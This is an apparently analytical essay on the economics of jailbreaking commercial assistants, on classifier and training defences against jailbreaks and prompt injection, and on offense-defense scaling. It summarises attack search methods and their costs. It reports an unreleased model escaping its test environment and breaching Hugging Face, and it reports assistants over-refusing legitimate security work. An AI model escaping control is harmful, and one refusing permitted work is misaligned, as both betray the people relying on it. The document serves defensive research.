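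A longer search would probably not have gained much, since slightly more than half of the adaptive attack's successes against each Fable model came at the first of three steps. Franco abandoned a further campaign against Fable 5.1 after running out of credits. The credits presumably paid for queries to the target, because the attack model ran on local hardware. Access to the target can be the largest expense for an attacker who has a free model and no training costs.

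### How capable the attacker has to be

A free starting model is only useful if it is good enough at attacking. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) measured how well models attack by pairing 22 attack models with 29 targets, for more than 600 combinations. None of the attackers had been trained specifically to attack. Safety-trained models tend to refuse to attack, so the researchers first trained the refusals out of them, which took about 1,500 examples. They then ran four automated attacks on 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 attempts at each.

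They measured general ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. An attacker's average success rate rose almost in a straight line with its exam score. For each target, the researchers took the best success rate *p* that each attacker reached, converted it to log-odds,

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)),

and fitted a straight line against the gap in ability between attacker and target. A straight line in log-odds is an S-shaped curve in success rates. An attacker far ahead of its target nearly always succeeds, and one far behind nearly always fails. Between the two extremes, a small change in the gap makes a large difference, so an attacker there may gain more from downloading a better starting model than from training the old one for longer.

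Four early Llama models are exceptions to the curve because they resisted attack much better than expected from their exam scores. Panfilov and colleagues attribute this to heavy safety training and left the four models out of the fit for all targets together. Davies found a much weaker relationship among the models that the UK AI Security Institute tested, where capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks (R² = 0.097). He attributes the variation to engineering effort instead. The two findings are compatible if capability matters mainly when comparing models with similar safeguards. Developers of commercial assistants spend very different amounts on safeguards, which could easily hide the effect of capability.

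Narrow training can also make up for a lack of general ability. Nellessen and Kachman's attacker had less than a quarter as many parameters as its target. Panfilov and colleagues' curve describes general-purpose models instructed to attack, so it probably understates how well a specialised model can attack.

### The AI Security Leaderboard

The best public figures on the cost of jailbreaking commercial assistants come from FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard, published in July 2026, which did not involve training an attack model. Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from research papers, code repositories and public forums. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways, called variants. The researchers drew 1,000 variants at random, and one experienced red-teamer assembled another 500 by hand.

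The researchers tested all 1,500 variants on four flagship models: Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. The test set had 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber). Running every variant on every request would have taken more than two million prompts, so they tested in three stages and treated each domain separately.

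1. Each variant faced 8 requests per domain and went forward if it worked on at least 4.
2. The survivors faced 24 new requests and had to work on at least 12.
3. The remaining variants faced all 72 requests in the domain. Those that worked on at least 54, or 75 per cent, counted as universal jailbreaks.

The first stage needed 240,000 prompts for the four models, about a ninth of the full number.

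| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random variants | From 500 expert variants | Average cost of one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than about $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than about $14,200 |

The true counts for Grok and Gemini are probably higher, because the automated judge missed 23.6 per cent of successful answers across all domains and counted only 2.3 per cent of failed ones as successful. The researchers also tested two older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and found no universal jailbreaks in either.

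Neither search found a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology, although the expert's variants had produced ten against its predecessor, Grok 4.3. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, therefore overstates the result when it describes $58 as enough to get harmful information in every domain tested. A jailbreak counted towards the $58 average even if it was universal in only one domain.

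### From test results to a price

The $58 and $278 are averages, calculated by dividing the amount FAR.AI spent on each model by the number of universal jailbreaks found. They imply total spending of about $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini. But most attackers need only one jailbreak and would stop once they found it. Timm and colleagues estimate in an appendix what such an attacker would pay.

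Their imagined attacker tries the variants in random order, testing each on 8 requests and discarding it if fewer than 4 work. A variant that passes is tested on more requests, bringing the total to 103, and the attacker stops at the first variant that works on at least 75 per cent of them. A standard sample-size calculation gives 103 as the smallest number of requests for which the test would wrongly accept a variant with a true success rate of 75 per cent at most one time in twenty, and would accept one with a true rate of 85 per cent at least four times in five.

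In simplified notation, the expected cost is

*c* × [8 + *s* × (103 − 8)] × (*V* / *W*) × *R*

where *c* is the price of one attempt, *s* the share of variants that pass the screen, *V* the number of variants in the pool and *W* the number expected to pass both tests. The last term, *R*, is a correction for near-duplicates. It equals 1 if the successful variants are all different and grows as they become more alike.

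In an invented example, each attempt costs 5 cents, a tenth of variants pass the screen, and 10 out of 1,000 would pass both tests. The attacker uses an average of 17.5 attempts per variant, at about 88 cents per variant, and tries about 100 variants, so the total is about $88. If *R* is 1.5, the estimate rises to $131. Without the screen, every variant would need all 103 attempts, and the total would be $515 before multiplying by *R*.

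Excluding biology, the estimated cost of a first universal jailbreak ranges from $102 to $206 for Grok and from $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the domain. An attacker who didn't screen out bad candidates early would pay roughly 5 to 11 times as much. Much of the low price therefore comes from this screening, which takes no special skill.

The correction for near-duplicates overstates the cost to an attacker who draws at random from a fixed pool, because that attacker finds the first of ten working variants equally fast whether or not they resemble one another. Timm and colleagues argue that ten versions of one idea leave a model less exposed than ten different ideas. That difference matters to a developer, since one repair might stop all ten versions.

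Prices for individual domains also depend heavily on the method. Cyber is Grok's weakest domain in the launch post, at an average of $24 per jailbreak, but the most expensive of its four vulnerable domains in the appendix, at $206. The appendix gives less weight to near-duplicates and to variants that barely reach 75 per cent, and Grok's cyber jailbreaks may include many of both. The ranking of the models is more reliable. Across different screening settings, the median price across domains varied from $120 to $925 for Grok and from $285 to $3,300 for Gemini, but Grok was cheaper under every setting.

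### How no successes become a lower bound

For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the formula breaks down, because dividing by zero successes gives an infinite price. Timm and colleagues use a statistical rule of thumb called the rule of three instead. Suppose a fraction *p* of all possible variants are universal jailbreaks. The chance that 1,000 random draws all miss is

(1 − *p*)<sup>1,000</sup> ≈ *e*<sup>−1,000*p*</sup>

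which falls to 5 per cent when 1,000*p* is about 3. If more than 3 variants in 1,000 worked, the search would very probably have found one. The researchers therefore put 3 in place of the missing number of successes, which means that an attacker should expect to try at least 333 variants. Multiplying by the cost of testing gives their lower bound of about $14,200.

That figure is the same for every model and domain in which the search found nothing, so it can't show whether Fable 5 is harder to break than GPT-5.6 Sol, or than Grok in biology. The bound also applies only to random draws from this pool of variants. If 0.3 per cent of 100 million combinations succeeded, 300,000 would still work, and an attacker with some idea where to look could find one for much less.

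### What skill is worth

Of the expert red-teamer's 500 variants, 77 per cent were universal jailbreaks against Grok and 46 per cent against Gemini, compared with 6.3 and 1.8 per cent of the 1,000 random variants. The red-teamer therefore produced 6 times as many universal jailbreaks against Grok and 13 times as many against Gemini, from half as many variants.

The saving in money is smaller because skill helps find a jailbreak but not confirm it. In the first stage, the random search used about 635 prompts for each universal jailbreak it eventually found in Grok, and the expert search used about 52. Both searches then needed up to 96 more prompts in each domain to confirm that the jailbreak was universal.

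FAR.AI doesn't report how long the expert worked. If writing a variant takes five minutes and the expert earns $100 an hour, the labour for one universal jailbreak costs about $11 for Grok and $18 for Gemini. An unskilled attacker with the same software could instead use random search, spending $58 for Grok or $278 for Gemini. Skill and money are therefore substitutes against these two models, and an attacker needs little of either.

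None of the variants the expert chose succeeded against Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The expert had to spread the variants evenly over the 23 main types of attack in the collection and did not tailor them to any model. For the two weaker models, the success rates of expert and random variants were strongly correlated across domains (rank correlation 0.93), so the expert mostly exploited the same weaknesses as the random variants, but more efficiently.

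Experts who can adapt their approach to a model's replies are a more serious threat. In tests of earlier models, Davies's team eventually broke every system, taking between ten minutes and seven hours for each. At $100 an hour, that is $17 to $700 of labour. Strong safeguards thus seem to make expertise more valuable, because they may stop the cheap random search that breaks weaker models and leave only the few people who know how to learn from a model's refusals.

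Trained attack models could make that skill less scarce, but the evidence is thin. Ntais reports that human-written attacks succeeded 45.2 per cent of the time, compared with 81.0 per cent for the attack model. However, the human-written attacks came from earlier publications and weren't written for GPT-OSS-20B. The two figures may also come from different tests, because a 45.2 per cent success rate on one attempt at each of 200 requests would mean 90.4 successes, which is impossible.

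### What the leaderboard prices leave out

FAR.AI's prices cover little beyond the fees for using the models. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview with FAR.AI's head, Adam Gleave, describes them as API credits. They leave out the cost of building the search software. The launch post estimates that a person could find some of the building blocks in about fifteen minutes of searching, but turning them into a working tool takes longer. If one programmer needed a month at $50 an hour, the tool would cost $8,000, about 140 times the price of a Grok jailbreak. An attacker could spread that cost by reusing the tool against many models, while one who wanted only a single jailbreak might not use a tool.

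The prices also exclude the cost of closed accounts and of answers that are detailed but wrong. Timm and colleagues checked whether answers were specific and relevant but not whether they were accurate, so someone could pay for a jailbreak and get a recipe that doesn't work.

Those omissions make an attack look cheaper than it is, but the largest omission makes it look more expensive. FAR.AI left out every attack that adjusts itself to the target's replies, because running such searches for so many variants and requests would have cost too much. Gleave acknowledges that this was not the hardest possible test. Franco's results suggest how much adaptation matters against Anthropic's models. Fixed transformations succeeded in only 0.04 per cent of attempts on Fable 5, while the adaptive attack broke 5.02 per cent of requests. FAR.AI's finding of no universal jailbreaks in Fable 5 is about what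 one would expect from fixed attacks, and it gives little reason to think that an adaptive attacker would have to spend $14,200.

But Franco's figures don't measure the cost of a universal jailbreak either, because the adaptive attack ran a separate search for each request. It succeeded on 11.4 per cent of cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, and FAR.AI still found no single method that worked on three quarters of the cyber requests to the same model. An attacker may get one answer from a model for a few dollars, even if a universal jailbreak for that model would cost thousands.

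FAR.AI's July results also predate the newest models. Gray Swan tested two of these in November 2026, using its own set of attacks. A single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 5.7 per cent of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4 per cent of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If every attempt had the same chance of success, an attacker would need about 18 attempts on average for the first and 71 for the second. At a few cents per attempt, either would cost a few dollars at most.

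## What it costs to harden a general assistant

FAR.AI could get universal jailbreaks for Grok and Gemini for a few hundred dollars at most, but found none for Claude or GPT at any price it tried. To build that kind of resistance, a developer has to pay for finding attacks, making training data, retraining, filtering traffic and staff. It also leads to over-refusal, where the assistant turns down harmless requests. No developer publishes an itemised list of these costs, but Anthropic has described its safeguard classifiers in enough detail to estimate most of the items. These classifiers screen for attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

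### Building a classifier

Anthropic published the first system, Constitutional Classifiers, in early 2025. It has an input classifier and an output classifier, which Anthropic built in five steps.

1. Staff write a "constitution", a list in plain language of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. It permits explanations of high-school chemistry, for example, and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals.
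2. A language model that has had no training in refusal writes requests in every category, then answers them. Another model removes any refusals that slipped in anyway.
3. Software multiplies the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
4. A model invents further attacks, so the training data doesn't consist only of attacks that people have already tried.
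5. Engineers train a language model on all of this to tell harmful content from harmless, adding a stock of innocent requests from outside contractors to limit over-refusal.

The output classifier has to work while the assistant is still writing, because users see an answer appear word by word. After every token, the classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful and cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold.

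Generating the data by machine is much cheaper than having people write it. Anthropic doesn't say how many examples it used, but a million examples of 2,000 tokens each would cost $20,000 at an assumed $10 per million tokens. Paying people $50 an hour to write the same number by hand, at 5 to 15 minutes each, would cost between $4 million and $12.5 million. Responding to a new threat is also cheaper, because staff can change the constitution and generate new data from it.

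### Paying people to break it

Anthropic then invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered rewards of up to $15,000. According to Anthropic, 183 of them made a serious attempt over two months. The company usually gives their total effort as more than 3,000 hours, which is the low end of its estimate, while its central estimate is 4,720 hours. Nobody found one method that got the prototype to answer all ten forbidden questions, even when an answer needed only half the detail an unguarded model would give to count.

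At $100 an hour, 4,720 hours of labour would cost $472,000. A contest is much cheaper for the organiser because most participants win little or nothing. In the public trial of February 2025, 339 people who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours in total. Anthropic paid $55,000 to the four who got past all eight, or about $15 for each of those hours. One of the four found a universal jailbreak, at least five days after the trial opened.

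Testing can also expose faults that more classifier training would not fix. One report from the first contest looked like a universal jailbreak until Anthropic traced it to a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Finding and repairing such errors is ordinary engineering work and counts as a staff cost.

### The two-stage design

Testers later found attacks in which neither the request nor the answer looked harmful on its own. Anthropic responded with an "exchange classifier", which reads each answer together with its request. Testers found it harder to beat, but it cost 50 per cent more to run than the original pair. Most of the work on the second system, Constitutional Classifiers++, went into reducing that cost.

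The saving comes from giving most traffic only a cheap check. A first stage screens everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a better and more expensive second stage. The average cost of checking one exchange is then

*c*<sub>1</sub> + *e* × *c*<sub>2</sub>

where *c*<sub>1</sub> and *c*<sub>2</sub> are the costs of the two stages and *e* is the share of traffic that reaches the second. In Anthropic's first version, the first stage was a small classifier that cost a third as much as the second and passed on about 10 per cent of traffic. If the second stage costs 1 unit, the average is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. More than three quarters of that goes on the first stage, so the obvious next step was to find a cheaper one.

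Anthropic replaced the earlier first stage with a linear probe. As an assistant processes text, it produces large sets of numbers, called activations, which it normally discards. The probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds up the results to score harmfulness. For one mid-sized open model, Anthropic estimates that the probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The first stage therefore adds almost no computation. With 5.5 per cent of traffic going to the second stage, average computation falls to 0.055 units, about an eighth of what the earlier version used.

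Training a probe is awkward because each label applies to a whole exchange, and much of a harmful exchange is harmless. Anthropic first averages the scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd word can't set off an alarm. It then weights the error at each position *t* by

*w*<sub>t</sub> = exp(*z*<sub>t</sub>) / Σ<sub>s</sub> exp(*z*<sub>s</sub>)

where *z*<sub>t</sub> is the averaged score at that position and the sum runs over all positions. An innocent opening has low scores and barely affects the training, while the passage that gives a harmful exchange away counts heavily. So does a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange, which is sensible because one alarm in real use blocks the rest of the answer.

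For exchanges that reach the second stage, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Their mistakes overlap less than those of two ordinary classifiers, so combining them catches attacks that either alone would miss. The probe can also have a low threshold for flagging exchanges, because it doesn't refuse any by itself. About one in 110 of the exchanges it sends to the second stage ends in a refusal.

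In the table below, a serious vulnerability is an attack that gets a model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Running cost (original pair = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Rate per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
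| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, small classifier first | 27.8 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, probe first | 3.5 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Only part of the saving comes from using two stages. Anthropic also switched to a newer model for the second-stage classifier, which by itself cut the cost about threefold.

### What the percentages compare

Anthropic's summary figures for the first system are 23.7 per cent more computing and 0.38 percentage points more refusals. For the second, they are about 1 per cent for computing and 0.05 per cent for refusals. The two sets of figures have different baselines, so they are not directly comparable.

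Both computing figures are percentages of the cost of running the assistant, but they refer to different assistants. The first system guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the 1 per cent figure for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0, a larger model. The same filter would add about 3 per cent to the cost of an assistant that cost a third as much to run. Still, the 1 per cent figure is roughly consistent with the table, which puts the final design at 3.5 per cent of the original pair's cost, since 3.5 per cent of 23.7 per cent is about 0.8 per cent.

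The refusal figures are harder to reconcile because they measure different things. The 0.38 points are an increase over Claude's existing refusal rate, measured on a sample of 5,000 conversations. That is a difference of about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. The 0.05 per cent is the share of all real queries that the second system flagged during a month of testing, when its results were recorded but not acted on. Some of those queries may have deserved refusal.

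Anthropic describes the change in refusal rate from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent as an 87 per cent drop. But when it rebuilt the original pair of classifiers for the second study, they refused only 0.073 per cent of real traffic. The drop from that rate is about a third, and both intermediate designs refused less than the final one. Most of the improvement for users probably came from better tuning of the old design.

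The 3,000 hours of testing went into a prototype that refused far more than Anthropic could tolerate in a product. The version with the 23.7 per cent overhead faced 10,000 machine-written attacks, whose success rate fell from 86 to 4.4 per cent. So the version that survived the contest was not the one Anthropic could afford to run. For the final two-stage system, Anthropic reports running costs for the same design that testers spent 1,736 hours attacking without finding a universal jailbreak. I consider having both results for one design the main advance of the second system, ahead of any single percentage.

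Although no universal jailbreak was found in 1,736 hours, by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as one every 580 hours or so, which is about $58,000 of labour at $100 an hour. One serious vulnerability is also too few to rank the designs, because the 95 per cent interval for its rate runs from almost zero to 0.028 per 1,000 attempts and includes every other rate in the table. Contest participants may not be the most dangerous attackers. They found no universal jailbreak in the two-stage version that runs a small classifier first, but experts outside the contest did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

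Filters can also force attackers to use methods that make the model's answers less accurate. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 on a hard science exam under two attacks of the kind that had beaten the original classifiers. Its accuracy fell from 74.2 per cent to 32.3 per cent with one and 49 per cent with the other. An attacker who wants correct instructions may have to keep searching for a method that reduces accuracy less.

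### A year's bill

Converting overheads into dollars requires knowing what a developer spends on serving its models. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Downing's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that less than a third of that went on serving customers. Serving therefore cost at most $3 billion in six months, or $6 billion a year at the same rate.

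An overhead of 23.7 per cent on $6 billion is $1.4 billion a year, and an overhead of 1 per cent is $60 million. Both are upper limits, because Anthropic doesn't have to run these classifiers on every model. They may also soon be out of date, since the research firm Sacra puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending at $9.863 billion for the third quarter alone. If a third of that went on serving, and spending continued at the same rate for a year, the two overheads would be $3.1 billion and $130 million.

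The next table compares the 1 per cent with rough estimates of the other costs. The staff figure is based on each of the 29 people named on the second study spending four to six months on it, at a full cost of $400,000 a year. The over-refusal figure is based on the $5 loss per wrong refusal from the earlier hypothetical example, with every refusal counted as wrong.

| Item | Estimate |
|---|---|
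| Finding attacks (1,736 hours at $100) | $174,000 |
| Generating training data | $20,000 |
| Staff | $4–6 million |
| Running the filter | up to $60 million a year |
| Over-refusal, per billion requests | $2.5 million |

Anthropic doesn't report the cost of training the classifiers, so it is missing here. For models of this size, it is probably small compared with the salaries. Some of it recurs because a probe reads the activations of one particular assistant, so the next release needs a new probe.

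Filtering accounts for most of the cost even at 1 per cent, which explains why a developer would assign 29 people to making a filter cheaper. Even if only a tenth of Anthropic's traffic had needed the filter, the drop from 23.7 to 1 per cent would have saved enough to cover the highest estimate of staff costs in under three weeks.

### Training the assistant against prompt injection

Filters don't change the assistant. The alternative is to retrain it, and *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports the cost and results of doing so to defend against prompt injection. The paper assumes that the software around the assistant labels each piece of text as trusted or untrusted, so the assistant has to learn to ignore instructions in the untrusted text.

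Each of their 19,157 training examples contains a user's request and some untrusted text with an injected instruction. The good answer is whatever the original model writes when the injection is absent, and the bad answer is one that obeys it. Nobody has to label anything by hand. An earlier defence, Meta-SecAlign, used much the same data with a standard method called direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the margin

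*m* = β × [log(π(good | *x*<sub>inj</sub>) / π<sub>0</sub>(good | *x*)) − log(π(bad | *x*<sub>inj</sub>) / π<sub>0</sub>(bad | *x*))].

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, π<sub>0</sub> is the same probability for the original model, *x*<sub>inj</sub> is the input with the injection, and β sets the strength of the comparison. The two methods differ only in *x*, the input given to the original model, which contains the injection in DPO but not in SecPO.

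Suppose the original model prefers the bad answer by nine to one when the injection is present, and the good answer by 99 to one when it is absent. Partway through training, the new model is evenly split on the injected input. DPO compares it with the original model on the same injected input, so its odds of giving the good answer are already nine times the reference odds. SecPO compares it with the original model on the input without the injection, so its odds are still only 1/99 of the reference odds. With β at 0.1, as in the study, SecPO's training update on this example is about 1.4 times as strong as DPO's. SecPO's update is weaker on examples where the injection made little difference to the original model's preference.

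Chen and colleagues also used adversarial training. For each example, an attack model got 240 attempts to find an injection that worked on the current version of the assistant, for a total of 4.6 million attempts. Training Llama 3.1 8B this way took 18 hours on 16 H200s (a newer Nvidia processor than the A100), or about $1,150 at an assumed $4 per GPU-hour. The search also needed about nine million calls to the commercial Gemini models that served as the attack model and the judge. At a tenth of a cent per call, that adds $9,000.

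The researchers then reused the saved attacks to train a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, in 7 hours on 8 processors, for about $220. They have published the attacks, so other developers can also skip the expensive step. Published attack models help attackers in the same way.

The main test, AgentDojo, gives an assistant tools such as email and plants prompt injections in what it reads. An attacker allowed up to 800 attempts on each of 80 tasks succeeded on 78.8 per cent of them against Meta-SecAlign and 8.8 per cent against SecPO. On a separate instruction-following test with Qwen, adversarial training alone cut the same kind of attack's success rate from 93.7 to 60.9 per cent, and adding the new comparison cut it to 13.3 per cent.

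Training hardly changed Qwen's usefulness. Its average over six tests of science, mathematics and following instructions was 88.9 per cent before training and 89.1 per cent after. On a test that requires it to change its plans according to what it reads, it completed 71.7 per cent of tasks both before and after. That test has only 60 tasks, however, so it could easily miss a small loss.

### From $5.92 to $34.90

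The mean cost of a successful attack on AgentDojo was $0.88 against the undefended model, $5.92 against Meta-SecAlign and $34.90 against SecPO. The sixfold rise that Chen and colleagues report is therefore relative to Meta-SecAlign, an earlier defence. The SecPO mean is based on only seven successes, and the median was $13.20.

These averages also leave out the money spent on failed attacks, which matters much more for SecPO because 73 of the 80 attacks against it failed. If every failed attack used all 800 attempts at the average price per attempt, attackers spent about $18 per breach for Meta-SecAlign and $1,300 for SecPO. On that assumption, SecPO raised the attacker's cost per breach about 75-fold.

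But the dollar figures depend on an expensive attack model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Chen and colleagues have also published a version of the attack that runs on cheaper models and costs less than $200 for all 80 tasks, even if every attempt fails. If this version broke the same seven tasks, each breach would cost less than $29 on average.

### Hardening one domain or all of them

Both of Anthropic's systems cover a narrow set of subjects, and the cost of breaking an assistant depends heavily on the subject. Davies gives an example of a model that his team broke in about five hours on biological misuse and in about ten minutes on other harmful requests. At $100 an hour, those attacks would cost about $500 and $17. He attributes the difference to developers' dedicated work on a small set of dangerous requests.

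Extending the same protection to every subject would take more computing and refuse more traffic than a single narrow filter does. If a developer ran 20 separate filters like Anthropic's, each adding 1 per cent to computing and refusing a different 0.05 per cent of traffic, together they would add 20 per cent to computing and refuse 1 per cent of traffic. One classifier could cover several subjects and save some of the computing, but the refusals would be harder to avoid. The 0.05 per cent figure is also probably too low for most subjects, because many more people have an innocent reason to ask about medicines, locks or flaws in software than about purifying nerve agents.

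Training against prompt injection seems to generalise more easily. Chen and colleagues trained only on short written examples, yet their model also resisted injections during long tasks with tools and instructions hidden in pictures. Attacks using pictures succeeded 80 to 100 per cent of the time on the undefended model and never on the trained one. A likely reason is that the model only has to identify where an instruction came from. A jailbreak comes from the user, whose instructions the assistant is supposed to follow, so the assistant has to judge the request itself, and that judgement differs from one subject to the next.

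### Whether smarter models protect themselves

Davies found a weak correlation between models' capability and their resistance to attack. This counts against the view, which he recalls some people holding, that the problem would fade as models improved because a clever enough model would recognise what an attacker was doing. The correlation comes from a competition that his institute ran with Gray Swan, and it uses scores on a single science exam to measure capability, which he calls flawed. The developers of the most capable models may also spend the most on safeguards, in which case even the weak correlation overstates the effect of capability.

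His times of ten minutes and five hours are better evidence because they come from the same model. It was equally capable in both tests, but the time needed to break it differed 30-fold. Chen and colleagues' results also suggest that resistance to attack depends on more than capability. Their attacker succeeded on 90 per cent of tasks against Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much larger model than Qwen3.6-27B, and on 81.3 per cent against Qwen before its training. Training with a few hundred dollars' worth of extra computing cut the rate against Qwen to 8.8 per cent.

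More capable models help indirectly by making hardening cheaper, but a developer still has to decide to do it. Anthropic's newer classifier model did the same job at about a third of the cost, and capable models write the training data that people used to have to write.

### Refusals in the middle of an incident

Strict safeguards can reduce the number of tasks an assistant completes. On the test that requires changes of plan, Claude Opus 5.0 completed 70.0 per cent of tasks and GPT-5.5 completed 83.3 per cent, a difference of eight tasks out of 60. Chen and colleagues reviewed the results and attributed much of Opus 5.0's shortfall to excessive refusals. On a larger set of tasks with injections, only 2.2 per cent of attacks succeeded against Opus 5.0, compared with 20.8 per cent for GPT-5.5, but Opus 5.0 completed fewer of its users' tasks (58.2 per cent, compared with 71.2 per cent).

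An average refusal rate can also hide who gets refused. A rate of 0.05 per cent is trivial if refusals are spread evenly across users, but a filter for cyberattacks will mostly stop people who work in security, and it may stop them when a delay does the most harm. In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026) complains on behalf of security teams that every refusal sends an analyst back to doing the work by hand, while attackers can switch to open models that refuse much less.

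Bianco's main example is from July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face asked its usual commercial model to help investigate, but the model refused. Its staff lost time switching to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. Bianco notes that most organisations don't have the expertise to make that switch at short notice.

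Developers can reply that they don't have to treat all users alike. Vetted-access programmes such as OpenAI's Daybreak lower the refusal rate for security workers who have verified their identity. These workers lose the most from refusals, and the rate stays the same for everyone else. Chen and colleagues see another benefit in this approach, because if leading models write prompt injections only for approved researchers, defenders can train against stronger attacks than most criminals can produce. Chen and colleagues also found that recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models refuse to write prompt injections, but several Chinese models still help, including the one that judges attacks in the cheap version of their own method.

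Vetting addresses the complaint about everyday work better than the one about emergencies, because a company has to apply before it knows it will need access. A small firm without a security team may never think to apply. Approved accounts are also worth more to a thief than ordinary ones, so the developer has to use some of what it saves on refusals to monitor them. The developer also still decides what the model will do, which is Bianco's deeper objection. Bianco advises security teams to track how often their model refuses and to have another model ready.

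## What happens when both sides spend more

A measured cost of breaking an assistant applies only to the time when it was measured. Developers' budgets are growing and attackers can afford more computing each year, so the balance between them could shift even without new attacks or defences.

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) analyzes how growth in both sides' spending affects invasions, missile attacks and the search for software flaws. For invasions and software flaws, this growth helps the attacker while both budgets are small and the defender once both are large. For example, a wall along half a border is nearly useless because invaders can go around it, so building the second half adds far more protection than building the first. France didn't extend its Maginot Line along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany took advantage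 of the gap in 1940.

Their model of software flaws makes the pattern exact. Suppose a program has *N* undiscovered flaws. The attacker searches with effort *A* and the defender with effort *D*, one unit of effort finds one flaw on average, and the defender repairs whatever it finds. If the two search independently, the attacker can expect to hold

min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) / *N*

flaws that still work. With ten flaws and one unit of effort on each side, that is 0.9 flaws. With five units each it is 2.5, and with ten each it is zero, because the defender has found everything.

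It follows that the attacker needs *N*/(*N* − *D*) units of effort to expect one working flaw, and that the scaling slope is *D*/(*N* − *D*). For ten flaws:

| Defender's effort | Attacker's effort for one working flaw | Cost ratio | Scaling slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11 | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.6 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 2 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 8 | 5 | 1.6 | 4 |
| 9 | 10 | 0.9 | 9 |

The slope rises above 1 once the defender has found half the flaws, so a slope below 1 in an experiment may mean only that the defender has not yet found that many.

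### Whether AI safeguards fit the pattern

This pattern occurs whenever four conditions hold: full coverage of a weak point stops attacks there, enough spending buys full coverage of every weak point, the attacker can find thinly covered points when the defender spends less, and one opening is enough for the whole attack to succeed.

AI safeguards clearly meet the last two conditions, and they largely meet the first, since a developer that knows about a particular jailbreak can usually train against it or filter it out. It is doubtful that they meet the condition of full coverage. FAR.AI's building blocks alone can be combined in more than 100 million ways. Training against some attacks also protects against similar ones, so a developer doesn't have to deal with each combination separately, but nobody knows how many dissimilar kinds exist. Each new model or tool may also add weak points,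 whereas in the software model, no new flaws appear. Over-refusal also limits how much protection a developer can apply at any one point.

Missile defence has a similar problem, and Garfinkel and Dafoe expect growth there to favour the attacker throughout. Interceptors sometimes miss, and a ship can't pack them closely enough to stop everything because they would get in each other's way. If each interceptor stops its missile nine times in ten, ten missiles against ten interceptors produce one hit on average, and 1,000 against 1,000 produce 100. A filter with a fixed miss rate has the same effect. If the number of attacks grows a hundredfold, a hundred times as many get through, even if the developer pays to check every request.

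The developer does better if both sides tend to find the same flaws. This overlap seems plausible where attackers rely on published tools, because the developer can run those tools first.

### Measuring the slope on small models

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) measured how attack and defence costs grow together. They used open models from the Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, with 7.6 million to about 14 billion parameters, and turned most of the models into classifiers that sort text into two groups.

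Two of the six classification tasks were spotting spam and judging whether a film review was positive. In two more, the model compared a pair of conversations of the kind developers train assistants on and picked the more helpful or the more harmless one. The last two followed mechanical rules, checking whether two passwords matched and which of two words was longer. An attack succeeded if it flipped an answer the model had got right. The main attack used gradients, so it needed the model's weights. A seventh task tested whether Qwen2.5 chat models refused harmful requests.

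Size alone did not reliably protect models. On film reviews, the attack flipped nearly every answer from the smallest Pythia model and fewer than 20 per cent from the largest. But on spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On the word length task, size made no visible difference.

The researchers then ran repeated rounds of adversarial training on Pythia models of up to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion.

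1. They attacked 200 training examples and added the results to a pool.
2. They drew 1,000 examples, at most 800 of them from the pool and the rest unaltered, so that the model didn't forget its original task.
3. They trained the model on these examples and saved a copy.
4. They started again with a stronger attack, because the model soon learned to resist the old one.

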